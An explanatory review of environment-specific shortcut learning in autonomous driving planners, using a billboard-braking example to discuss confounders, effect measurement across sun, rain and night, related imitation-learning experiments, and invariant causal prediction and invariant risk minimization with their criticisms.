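# Shortcuts tied to weather and lighting in autonomous driving, and how to detect them

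## What an environment-specific shortcut is

An environment-specific shortcut is a faulty decision rule that an automated driving system follows only in some light or weather conditions. An example is a planner that brakes for roadside billboards in sunny scenes but drives past the same billboards at night. This example comes from a 2026 synthetic benchmark whose builders deliberately wrote the fault into a simulated planner. Braking for a billboard that stands clear of the lane is always a mistake, because the billboard cannot obstruct the car, but a night drive would not reveal the fault.

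### Planners, shortcuts and confounders

The planner is the part of a driving system that outputs the car's intended path. An end-to-end planner is a single network that runs from sensor input to path, which lets developers tune perception, prediction and planning toward one objective. According to *CausalDrive* (2026), early work established imitation learning as an effective way to train such networks. Developers collect recordings of human driving and adjust the network until its path matches the driver's. The recordings show what the driver did but not why. If the driver braked for a queue while a billboard was in view, both appear in the recording, and nothing in the training target marks the queue as the reason for braking.

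*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Some rules fail even on the training data, and others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut passes both tests but fails when testers change something that accompanied the right answer throughout training. The intended rule passes all three tests. In the paper's toy experiment, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned the position. Similarly, testing a driving planner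 on held-out drives from the same fleet will not reveal a shortcut if those drives have the same mixture of sunshine, billboards and braking as the training drives.

A coincidence in the recordings does no harm until a trained network relies on it. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, therefore distinguish spurious correlations from shortcuts. A spurious correlation is a link in the data between the target and an input feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a link. They also divide spurious correlations into world-induced ones, which exist outside the dataset too, and sampling-induced ones, which come from how the data was collected. In driving, billboards might correlate with slowing down because advertisers favour busy junctions, where drivers slow down anyway.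 That correlation would be world-induced. A sampling-induced one might link billboards to clear weather because a test fleet passed its only billboard-lined road on clear afternoons. Most sampling-induced correlations are accidental, though attackers and researchers sometimes introduce them deliberately.

A network may not learn a pattern exactly as it appears in the training data. For example, billboards might coincide with braking only in the sunny recordings, but the trained planner might still brake for them at night. That would be a global shortcut, one the planner follows in every environment observed, even though it came from a coincidence in the sunny recordings. The training data can therefore suggest where to look for shortcuts, but the planner itself has to be tested.

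Many of these coincidences arise from a confounder, a condition that affects both what is in view and what the driver does, and so links the two without either causing the other. The time of day could be a confounder. Late on a clear afternoon, low sun lights up the billboards along an eastbound road while commuter traffic makes drivers brake, so bright billboards and braking occur together. Steinmann and colleagues note that many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, here the billboard, and they advise reserving the word for the common cause. They also point out that some shortcuts need no confounder. A consequence of an action can serve as a cue for it, as with a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes.

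### The effect of a cue in one environment

An environment, in this field, is a set of data that share the conditions under which somebody recorded them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, count places, times, measuring circumstances and outside interventions among such conditions. For driving, the obvious candidates are sun, rain and night. The cue is the object or image feature under test, and its effect in environment e is

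D(e) = P(brake | cue put in, e) − P(brake | cue taken out, e).

P is the share of scenes in e in which the planner brakes. A tester takes the sunny scenes, makes two versions of each that differ only in the billboard, and runs the planner on both. In an invented example, if the planner brakes in 45 of 100 sunny scenes with the billboard and in 5 of 100 without it, D(sun) is 0.40. If the figures at night are 5 and 5, D(night) is zero. The definition uses the words "put in" and "taken out" because comparing scenes that happen to have billboards with scenes that happen to have none would reintroduce the confounder, since the two groups may also differ in traffic. This follows the usual practice in causal inference, where an effect is a contrast between the outcomes under two clearly defined interventions (Bulbulia, 2024, *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*).

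The planner's dependence on the cue is environment-specific if D(e) differs between environments. It is spurious if D(e) departs from zero although the right value is zero. These are separate questions. A tester can answer the first by measurement. The second depends on what the planner is supposed to do, and no comparison of sun with rain will settle it. Every combination of answers can occur:

| Kind | Example | D(e) as measured | Right value of D(e) |
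|---|---|---|---|
| Global shortcut | Mailbox beside the road; the planner brakes for it everywhere | Above zero, much the same in sun, rain and night | Zero |
| Environment-specific shortcut | Billboard; the planner brakes for it only in sun | Above zero in sun, zero in rain and at night | Zero |
| Environment-dependent causal response | Pedestrian near the lane; the planner takes more care at night | Above zero, larger at night | Above zero, larger at night |
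| Harmless object | Roadside tree; the planner does not react | Zero everywhere | Zero |

Much of the literature treats whether a correlation is stable and whether it is right to rely on as the same question. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, explain that such correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when the data shifts. Applied to a planner's behaviour across three kinds of weather, this definition would clear the mailbox rule, which is wrong but perfectly stable, and flag the extra care for pedestrians at night, which is right but unstable.

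The equation is easier to defend if it covers all possible environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues intend, including hypothetical ones without the Sun. The mailbox rule would surely fail in one of those, but a tester with recordings of sun, rain and night cannot check it there. The pedestrian cue could also be described more fully, as "pedestrian in the dark", so that a single fixed rule covers day and night. But "billboard in sunshine" is then a fixed rule too, so the fuller description would excuse the faulty cue as well as the good one. Stability is therefore useful evidence about D(e), but the right value has to come from somewhere else.

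Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers for their reasons for calling a correlation spurious. 126 papers said that it fails to generalise, 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, 80 that it does harm and 53 that a human would not use it. Only 12 relied on causality. Some papers gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang also quote a team that uses "environment-specific" to mean spurious, a usage the table rules out.

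For a billboard well clear of the road, all these grounds lead to the same conclusion. The mailbox is a little harder because careful human drivers slow down in residential streets, and mailboxes are one sign of such a street. Someone who wants human-like driving might therefore defend a reaction to them. D(e) helps because it holds the rest of the scene fixed. The houses, driveways and parked cars remain in both versions of the picture and are enough to mark the street as residential, so removing the mailbox alone should change nothing, or almost nothing.

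### What a difference in D(e) can and cannot mean

Small differences in D(e) between environments deserve some suspicion, because they can depend on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. Bulbulia gives an example that carries over to driving. Suppose a planner brakes in 5% of dry scenes without the cue and 10% with it, and in 15% of rainy scenes without the cue and 20% with it. D(e) is five percentage points in both environments, but the ratio is 2 in dry weather and about 1.33 in rain. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a glossary for medical researchers, gives the general rule that if the exposure and the grouping variable both influence the outcome, the effect must vary between the groups on at least one of the two scales. Rain influences braking by itself, and so does any cue the planner responds to, so some variation is nearly guaranteed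 whether the response is sound or a shortcut. The billboard case avoids this problem because an effect that is present in sunshine and absent at night varies on both scales.

Grouping drives into broad environments can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the planner reacts to billboards only when the sun is low, with an effect of 0.60, and the sun is low in a quarter of the sunny scenes. The average effect over all sunny scenes is then 0.15, which a tester who groups the drives as "sun", "rain" and "night" may mistake for noise. Opposite reactions within one group can average to zero.

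Weather can play two roles, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. In the training drives, it may be a confounder, which explains how the network learned the rule. In the trained planner, it is an effect modifier, meaning that the strength of the cue's effect depends on the weather. EFSA's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence*, written for European food-safety assessments, treats effect modification as "entirely different from confounding" and gives the example of an exposure that triples a disease rate in men and raises it by half in women. Testers remove a confounder to get the estimate right, but an effect modifier is part of the finding, and averaging over it would hide the differences between weather conditions that the test is meant to detect.

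### Lost sight, and weather as the cue

Sensor degradation, the loss of image information through glare, rain, fog or darkness, can also make a planner behave differently in different weather, without any learned association. If low sun washes out the part of the image where a pedestrian stands, the planner may fail to brake, which lowers D(e) for pedestrians in that environment. A better camera, a shaded lens or a second type of sensor can restore the missing information, but these will not fix a planner that brakes for billboards, because it does so even when the image is clear.

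Degradation can also make a global shortcut look environment-specific. Suppose a planner has learned to brake for billboards in any weather. On an unlit road at night, the camera barely picks them up, so D(night) is near zero and D(sun) is well above it, which is the pattern in the table's billboard row. The planner would still brake for a floodlit billboard at night. A near-zero D in one environment is therefore evidence of an environment-specific shortcut only if the tester has checked that the cue was still present in the sensor data.

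The weather itself can also be the cue. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) repeats a legend, popular with machine-learning teachers, about a tank detector built for the US military. In the story, the pictures with tanks and the pictures without them were taken on days with different weather, so the model learned to sort them by features like the number of blue pixels in the sky. A driving planner that slows whenever the picture is bright relies on the same kind of shortcut.

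To tell this apart from the billboard fault, a tester would have to vary the billboard and the light independently in the same scenes. With invented numbers again, a planner with the billboard fault might brake in 45 scenes of 100 when the billboard appears in sunshine, and in 5 of 100 under every other combination. A planner that slows for brightness might brake in 5 scenes of 100 in dull light and 30 in sunshine, with or without the billboard. Its D(e) is zero in both kinds of light, but its rate of braking without the billboard rises by 25 scenes in 100 from dull light to sunshine. Whether that is a fault is again a separate question, since rain and glare are good reasons to slow down but a blue sky is not.

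Recorded drives rarely allow this comparison, because nobody controlled the weather. Bulbulia distinguishes asking whether an effect differs across groups from asking what two interventions do together. For example, one can ask whether attending religious services affects people born in Australia and people born in Egypt differently without imagining any change of birthplace. Similarly, D(sun) and D(night) may differ in recorded drives because the sunny scenes come from motorways and the night scenes from a town. The planner would then treat billboards differently in the two sets of scenes even if sunlight does not switch the reaction on.

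### A billboard that reflects the sun

The definitions are harder to apply when the billboard is glossy and reflects low sun straight into the camera. Adding it to the scene may then trigger a reaction to billboards that the planner has learned, but the glare also hides part of the road, which may be a good reason to brake. D(sun) includes both effects, so its correct value is no longer clearly zero.

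Part of the problem is that "taken out" is now ambiguous, because an editor could remove the billboard together with its reflection or leave the glare behind. Bulbulia notes the same ambiguity in "weight loss" as a medical treatment, since both exercise and cancer cause it. The tester can resolve this by treating the glare as a mediator, a step on the path from the billboard to the braking, and comparing scenes with and without the billboard while holding the glare at a chosen level. This measures what Bulbulia calls a controlled direct effect. One way to do it could be to give the billboard a matte face. Suppose D(sun) is 0.40 with the glossy billboard and 0.10 with the matte one. The 0.10 comes from the learned association and should be zero, and the remaining 0.30 is the billboard's effect through the glare.

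This sort of split is hard to make in people because nobody can give a patient the treatment and also observe the mediator as it would have been without the treatment. It is easier with a planner because a tester can run the planner on any picture, including one with a billboard and no reflection. The picture does have to be convincing.

Some of the 0.30 may be sensible caution by a system that has lost sight of the road, but it would be a mistake to assume that all of it is. The glare may have hidden nothing important, or the planner may have learned to brake at bright patches themselves, which would be a shortcut with a different cue. A rule that began as a response to a real hazard can also be a shortcut. Human drivers dazzled by such a billboard may have braked for good reason, and a planner that copied them may associate braking with billboards in sunshine generally, including matte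 ones and ones that face away from the sun. It would then brake even with a clear view of an empty road.

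## Experiments on how training ties a cue to light or weather

A planner could learn to brake for billboards only in sunshine if sunshine, billboards and braking occurred together in its training drives and too few scenes showed them apart. Researchers have shown in controlled experiments that trained networks learn coincidences of this general kind, including one between daylight and heavy traffic. But a limited search of work up to 2026 found no experiment in which a trained driving network reacted to another cue only in one kind of light or weather. Support for that possibility comes from an argument about how training works and some evidence from related problems.

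### How the association could form

Suppose a test fleet records two roads, each in low sun and after dark. One is a commuter road lined with billboards, and the other is a quiet road with none. In low sun, drivers slow down on the commuter road because the evening queue forms then, and perhaps also because the light dazzles them. They drive freely on the quiet road at any hour, and on the commuter road once the queue has gone.

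The developers then train a planner by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, write the quantity that training reduces as

L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ).

Here oᵢ is one of N recorded pictures, aᵢ is what the driver did, π(oᵢ) is what the planner would do, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference. Using any feature of the picture that predicts the braking lowers L, whether that feature is the queue or the billboard.

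A network needs very little machinery to combine "billboard" with "sun". Each of its units adds up weighted inputs and a constant, then passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Let b be 1 if a billboard is in view and 0 otherwise, let s be 1 if the picture is bright and 0 otherwise, and take the unit

h = ReLU(b + s − 1) = max(0, b + s − 1).

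For a billboard in sunshine, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1, so h is 1. With only a billboard or only sunshine the sum is 0, and with neither it is −1, so h is 0 in all three cases. Two weights and a constant are therefore enough to represent "billboard and sun". Real brightness varies continuously. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, h equals s whenever a billboard is in view, so the reaction would fade gradually towards dusk.

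Whether training favours this unit depends on which scenes the fleet recorded. Suppose the fleet recorded 400 scenes, 100 for each combination of road and light, and the drivers braked only for the queue. The table gives the lowest mean squared error that each rule can reach, with braking counted as 1 and not braking as 0.

| Rule | Queue in all 100 sunny billboard scenes | No queue and no braking in 20 of the 100 | Queue in all 100, but glare hides it in 10 |
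|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for billboards | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Brake in bright light | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Brake for billboards in bright light | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Brake for visible queues | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |

When every sunny billboard scene also contains a queue, the faulty combined rule fits the recordings as well as the correct one. Which rule the network learns then depends on other factors, such as how easily it can detect a billboard compared with a distant queue. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) makes the similar point that nobody can distinguish true causes from coincidences that hold in every environment using training-data statistics alone.

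Only sunny scenes with a billboard and no braking provide evidence against the combined rule, which correctly predicts both the night scenes with billboards and the sunny scenes without them. If the fleet had recorded only the sunny commuter road and the dark quiet road, all four rules would fit perfectly. Adding the other two combinations may even make matters worse, because it rules out the simple shortcuts and leaves the environment-specific one. The penalty for the combined rule is also small if sunny billboard scenes without braking are rare. With one such scene in the 100, its error is only about 0.0025.

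Glare pushes training toward the shortcut. If glare hides the queue from the camera in 10 of the sunny scenes, the driver still brakes, and the billboard predicts the braking when the visible traffic does not. Sensor degradation during recording could therefore help create an association that persists when the view is clear.

Recorded driving data have gaps of this sort. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a widely used open-source driving simulator, treats the range of situations in the demonstrations as the fundamental limit on behaviour cloning. *CausalVAD* (2026) gives an example from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives with so much more straight driving than turning that a planner can learn to go straight by default.

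### Imitators that relied on their last action

The best-known demonstration of such a failure concerns braking, though it did not involve a real car. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models trained to imitate a human driver. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the model whose images include the light learns to brake only when the light is already on.

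That pair of cars is an illustration; de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on MountainCar (a small control problem in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill), a simulated hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained imitators with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, some with access to the previous action and some without. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a symbol on the screen.

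Imitators trained with and without the extra information both reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. When they acted for themselves, those without it approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action had the lower held-out error but played worse.

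A measurement from MountainCar helps explain why. De Haan and colleagues estimated how much information each input carried about the expert's next action. The two inputs that the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, which the expert did not use, carried 0.654. Training that selects features only by how well they predict the next action therefore gives no preference to the 0.377-bit input over the previous action.

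De Haan and colleagues also reproduce driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game GTA V. A planner that received its own past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when driving, it had 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and covered roughly half the distance. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of the same confusion, but the experiment did not isolate the feature responsible. *CausalVAD* tests a related problem, reliance on the car's own speed.

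A more recent experiment comes closer to testing the dashboard illustration. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) drew a simulated brake light and steering arrows along the top of CARLA camera frames, based on the driver's previous action. They were testing a training method that discourages the network from using parts of the image that contain no relevant objects. Even with this method, adding the icons lowered the driving score from 62.36 to 44.73 on the training routes. On new routes the score fell from 30.17 to 26.76, which could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 2.8.

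Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated the Atari version with human players and 15 games. Plain behaviour cloning scored lower in all 15 when the previous action was on the screen. The loss ranged from about 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack, so the harm from the same kind of coincidence can vary widely between tasks.

These experiments support the claim that cloning favours predictive features, whether or not they cause the expert's actions. An imitator's own braking controls the brake light, so an imitator that has not braked sees no light and continues not to brake. The billboard case differs because the billboard is there whatever the planner does. Braking for it would be a mistake from the first frame, so a tester could find the error with single pictures, without letting the planner drive.

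### Busy roads by day and empty roads in the evening

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, tied light to traffic in CARLA. During training in their Brightness task, many vehicles surrounded the agent's car in the daytime and none did in the evening. They swapped this pairing at test time.

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards instead of copying a driver. The table shows rewards relative to those of the standard agent, soft actor-critic (SAC), under the training pairing.

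| Agent | Training pairing | Swapped pairing |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no protection | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| RMDP-G, random noise added to the inputs | 1.04 | 0.55 |
| ATLA, worst-case changes to the inputs | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Active, seeks out uncertain situations | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| RSC-SAC, Ding and colleagues' method | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The standard agent lost almost half its reward. The agents trained to withstand noise or worst-case changes did no better, which makes sense because a small disturbance to a sunny, busy scene does not turn it into a dark, busy one. RSC-SAC creates the missing combinations during training. It takes one number describing a scene and replaces it with the value from another scene that differs greatly in that number but is otherwise similar. A learned model then predicts what would happen next. In the billboard example, this would mean inventing sunny billboard scenes without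 a queue.

The result is good evidence that a coincidence between light and traffic can harm a learned driving policy. It is less informative about camera-based planners, because the agents received 24 numbers describing the scene, not images. The robust agent's score under the training pairing also had a high standard deviation of 0.31.

Ding and colleagues classify the task as one where an irrelevant feature distracts the agent, so light itself is the cue. An agent might treat brightness as a sign of heavy traffic and drive on an empty daytime road as if other cars surrounded it. But the scores also fit another explanation. Since the agent never encountered other vehicles in the evening during training, it might have learned to respond to them only in daylight. Light would then determine whether the agent responds to another cue, and the fault would be failing to react to a real hazard.

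Separate scores for the two swapped conditions would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that mistakes brightness for traffic should do badly on the empty daytime road, while one that responds to vehicles only in daylight should do well there and badly in evening traffic. Ding and colleagues report a single score for the swapped pairing, so their experiment does not establish which rule the agent learned.

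### Data recorded in separate batches

Driving companies may record one city in one season and another city in the next, then merge the recordings. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied a similar practice in robotics, where developers train robot arms on collections of smaller datasets from different places. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, they trace shortcuts to little variety within each sub-dataset and to large gaps between sub-datasets, which they call fragmentation.

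Their mathematical argument uses two quantities. Let u stand for the factors that should decide the action, such as the road situation, and v for irrelevant ones, such as the look of the sky. Suppose u and v are independent within each of two equally large sub-datasets, and the sub-datasets have no values of u or v in common. The normalised mutual information between u and v, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is then

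4 / (C + 4).

C is the total entropy, or variety, of u and v within the two sub-datasets, in bits. If each city has only one kind of road situation and one kind of sky, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four equally common situations and four equally common skies, the four entropies are 2 bits each, C is 8, and the link falls to one third. But the sky still identifies the city, which rules out half of the situations. That clue remains unless the cities share conditions.

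Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on the link that falls as the overlap between the sub-datasets grows, reaching zero when they share all their values. This bound is too low if the proportions differ. Suppose 90% of scenes in one city are sunny and 90% are congested, compared with 10% and 10% in the other, and sun and congestion are independent within each city. Both cities have every combination, but the normalised mutual information between sun and congestion in the merged data is still about 0.32. Checking that a training set contains both sunny and rainy drives from each city is therefore not enough to rule out a link.

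In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained three robot models on pairs of sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera viewpoints and its own object positions. They then tested the models with viewpoints from one sub-dataset and object positions from the other. More variety within the sub-datasets and smaller gaps between them generally reduced shortcuts. But more varied object positions did not help a model without language input.

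They then fine-tuned a model that controls a real robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. The arm often performed the task associated with the camera position, even when instructed to do the other. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, lowered the score for this behaviour from 0.6 to 0. It also raised the success rate from 0.2 to 0.75 when each task was viewed from the other task's camera position.

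Adding variety to training data can also hurt performance. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success on crossed pairs dropped to zero. The driving equivalent might be adding a snowy city, a foggy city and a desert city to a dataset, each with its own roads and traffic. The dataset would cover more weather, but the weather would also identify the city more precisely.

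None of these experiments used driving data, so applying their results to driving is an inference. It seems reasonable for the basic mechanism, since weather and season change the whole image much as camera position does. But a car driven around a city for three months records far more varied scenes than a fixed camera above a table, which should weaken the effect. However, the assumption of independence within each sub-dataset is doubtful for driving. Rush hour links light to traffic within a single city, so the two can be correlated even when no sub-datasets are merged.

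The third object bridged the two sets of demonstrations. For the commuter road, a Sunday drive in low sun might do the same, since it would pass the billboards but meet no queue. Simply collecting more sunny and rainy miles could miss this combination.

### Light as a switch for another cue

In an environment-specific shortcut in the strict sense, the light switches a second cue on or off. Most of these experiments plant a coincidence that involves no such switch. The brake-light icons predict the action in every frame, whatever the weather. In Ding and colleagues' design, brightness is itself the misleading feature, as is the camera viewpoint in Xing and colleagues' design.

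The closest case with a trained network is a robot that takes books from a shelf, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). Its demonstrations showed two ways of extracting a book, each more common with a particular background colour, and pulling horizontally was more common with white. Against white, the trained robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, which made that book fall. The robot succeeded in 44% of trials. Rebalancing the demonstrations, after a search for the ones that caused the failures, raised this to 84%.

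The white background, a condition of the whole scene, seems to have kept the robot from reacting properly to the stacked book. But every test used that background, so the tests do not show how the robot reacted to a stacked book against another colour. The white background may simply have been a cue for pulling horizontally. Such causes are also easy to misdiagnose. Another method for finding bad demonstrations identified the stacked book as the cause instead of the background.

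Driving researchers often vary the weather for purposes other than studying learned cues. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes CARLA studies that train agents in mild conditions and test them in heavy rain or at sunset, and one that trains in late evening and tests at clear noon or in hard rain. A drop in performance in these studies could come from lost image information, unfamiliar images or a learned association. The designs do not separate these causes because they do not tie the weather to a particular cue during training.

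Banayeeanzade and colleagues' CARLA test also gives no evidence that the planner trained by plain cloning had learned a weather-dependent shortcut. They used recordings of where human drivers looked to guide the network's attention, then tested it on new routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. Guidance improved on plain cloning by 8.5% on the new routes and by 8.2% on familiar ones, which suggests a general benefit.

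In the synthetic benchmark behind the billboard example, light does switch the reaction on, but the builders wrote that rule into the planner, so the benchmark cannot show that training would produce such a switch. To test this directly, researchers could train one planner in CARLA on recordings in which every sunny billboard scene has a queue, and a second on the same recordings plus sunny billboards on empty roads. They would then test both on empty roads with every combination of billboard and light. If the first planner braked only for sunny billboards and the second did not brake, training would have produced the switch. If the first also braked for clearly visible billboards at night, it would have learned a global shortcut. If it slowed in every bright scene, light itself would be the cue.

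## Statistical tests that compare a model's behaviour across environments

A planner with an environment-specific shortcut reacts differently to the same cue in different light or weather, so a tester can look for the shortcut by comparing environments. This follows the statistical idea that a relation based on true causes should stay the same when conditions change. With enough scenes, the comparison can give strong evidence that a reaction depends on the environment, but it cannot show whether the reaction is a mistake. It also misses shortcuts that the planner uses in every environment.

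### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) describes a method for finding the direct causes of an outcome from data recorded under different conditions. The relation between an outcome and all of its direct causes should keep the same form in every environment, while the relation between the outcome and something that merely accompanies a cause may change.

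Suppose human drivers brake in 80% of scenes with a queue and in 10% of scenes without one, both in sunshine and at night. In sunshine, 90% of scenes with a billboard also have a queue, compared with 10% of scenes without a billboard. At night, 10% of scenes have a queue, with or without a billboard. The link between queue and braking is the same in both environments. But drivers brake in 73% of billboard scenes in sunshine and 17% at night, so the link between billboard and braking is unstable.

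In the linear version of the method, the null hypothesis (the claim that the tester tries to reject) for a set S of candidate causes is that in every environment e

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ + εᵉ.

Yᵉ is the outcome, Xᵉ the measured variables and εᵉ random noise. The coefficients γ are zero for every variable outside S. The constant μ, the coefficients and the noise distribution must be the same in all environments, and the noise must be independent of the variables in S. The variables may have any distribution in each environment, so queues can be common in one and rare in another. For a yes-or-no outcome such as braking, the matching hypothesis is that the probability of braking, given the variables in S, is the same in every environment.

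The analyst tests this hypothesis for every possible set of variables at a chosen error level α, such as 5%, and keeps only the variables that belong to every set that passes. Of the four sets in the example, the empty set fails because drivers brake more often by day than at night, and the billboard alone also fails. The queue passes both alone and with the billboard, which adds no information about braking. The method returns the queue because it is the only variable in both passing sets.

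With probability at least 1 − α, every variable the method returns is a true cause. This is because the true set of causes passes the test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, any variable common to all passing sets must belong to it. However, the method often returns few variables or none. With a single environment it returns none, because the empty set passes. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of system, with 1,000 data sets for each, and their method kept the rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%. The rates for all the competing methods reached 40% or more. Their method was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

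The guarantee also requires that the environment not act directly on the outcome or on a hidden variable that affects the outcome, though it may change the candidate causes in any way. Driving often violates this condition. For example, a wet road lengthens the stopping distance, so a careful driver brakes earlier for the same queue, and the true set of causes fails the test. If every other set fails too, the analyst learns nothing, but the method makes no false claim. Peters and colleagues describe a weaker version that allows direct effects on the outcome in a limited number of environments. The analyst could also add the wetness of the road to the candidate causes.

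The method is harder to apply to camera images. Just 20 candidate causes give more than a million sets to test, and an image has far more than 20 pixels. Pixels are also the wrong candidates, because a driver brakes in response to a queue of traffic rather than the pixels that depict it.

### Training for stability

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to bring the idea to images. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the data and minimises the average error, as behaviour cloning does. IRM keeps the environments apart. It divides the network into a part Φ that turns the image into features and a part w that turns the features into a prediction, and then aims to

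minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible predictor on top of Φ in every training environment e.

Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. If Φ's output includes the billboard, the best w for sunny scenes will use it and the best w for night scenes will not. No single w can then satisfy the condition, so Φ has to leave the billboard out.

This problem is very hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. Φ now produces the prediction itself, and training minimises

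Σₑ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · [dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]² }.

The second term is a penalty, weighted by λ, that measures whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in environment e. The penalty is positive if, for example, stronger predictions would reduce the error in sunny scenes and weaker ones would reduce it in night scenes.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

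| Training method | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) learned to rely on colour and did much worse than chance when the link between colour and label reversed. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) came fairly close to the accuracy of the model trained without colour.

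Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that stability across the training environments can carry over to all environments, but only for linear models and only if the training environments differ more than two random halves of one data set would. The proof requires more environments as the number of inputs grows. They considered this requirement pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they had no proof for non-linear networks.

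### Criticisms of invariant risk minimization

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which each image contains some features with a fixed relation to the label and others whose relation varies between environments. In the linear case, with unlimited data, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than varying features. Otherwise its solution relies on the varying features. A predictor that uses only the varying features can even have a lower training error than the right one. This is a problem for driving data split into sun, rain and night, because the three environments are outnumbered by varying features such as sky colour, shadows, wet asphalt, headlamp glare and traffic density.

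For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the correct predictor on the training data. In sufficiently different environments, however, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly all examples, and its accuracy is close to zero if the misleading correlations reverse.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that this construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that a network can memorise each one. This is a realistic concern for driving, since hardly any picture taken in full sun could be mistaken for one taken at night. The definition of invariance compares environments only where they produce the same features. If sunny and night scenes never produce the same features, a rule such as "brake for billboards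 in bright light" satisfies the definition because there is nothing to compare.

Their own criticism concerns the penalty. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour. The shape disagreed with the label in 10% of cases in every environment, and the colour in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments. When the colour disagreed in 90% of test cases, the squared-error loss was 0.28 for ERM, 0.18 for the full version of IRM and 0.38 for the practical version. The practical version did worse than ordinary training, even with unlimited data. Its predictions were slightly too strong when shape and colour agreed and too weak when they disagreed, and the two errors cancelled in the average that the penalty measures.

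Experimental results are also disappointing. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to invent IRM, compared ERM with eight alternatives under identical conditions on seven image data sets. They found that carefully run ERM did as well as any of the alternatives. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives results for six of these data sets, with an average accuracy of 70.9% for ERM and 70.6% for IRM. IRM was ahead on three and behind on three.

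Some researchers blame the way others have trained IRM. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) reports that the usual practice of training on large batches of images makes IRM unstable and can give a false ranking of its variants. On Colored MNIST, small batches worked better for every variant. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes how Ahuja and colleagues limited the information the features carry, to repair IRM for cases where the stable features completely determine the label. Such cases may be common in driving if a visible queue nearly always leads to braking. But the review also cites a case study in language processing that found little gain over ERM, and notes that IRM's performance depends on the amount of data and on how common and how strong the misleading correlation is.

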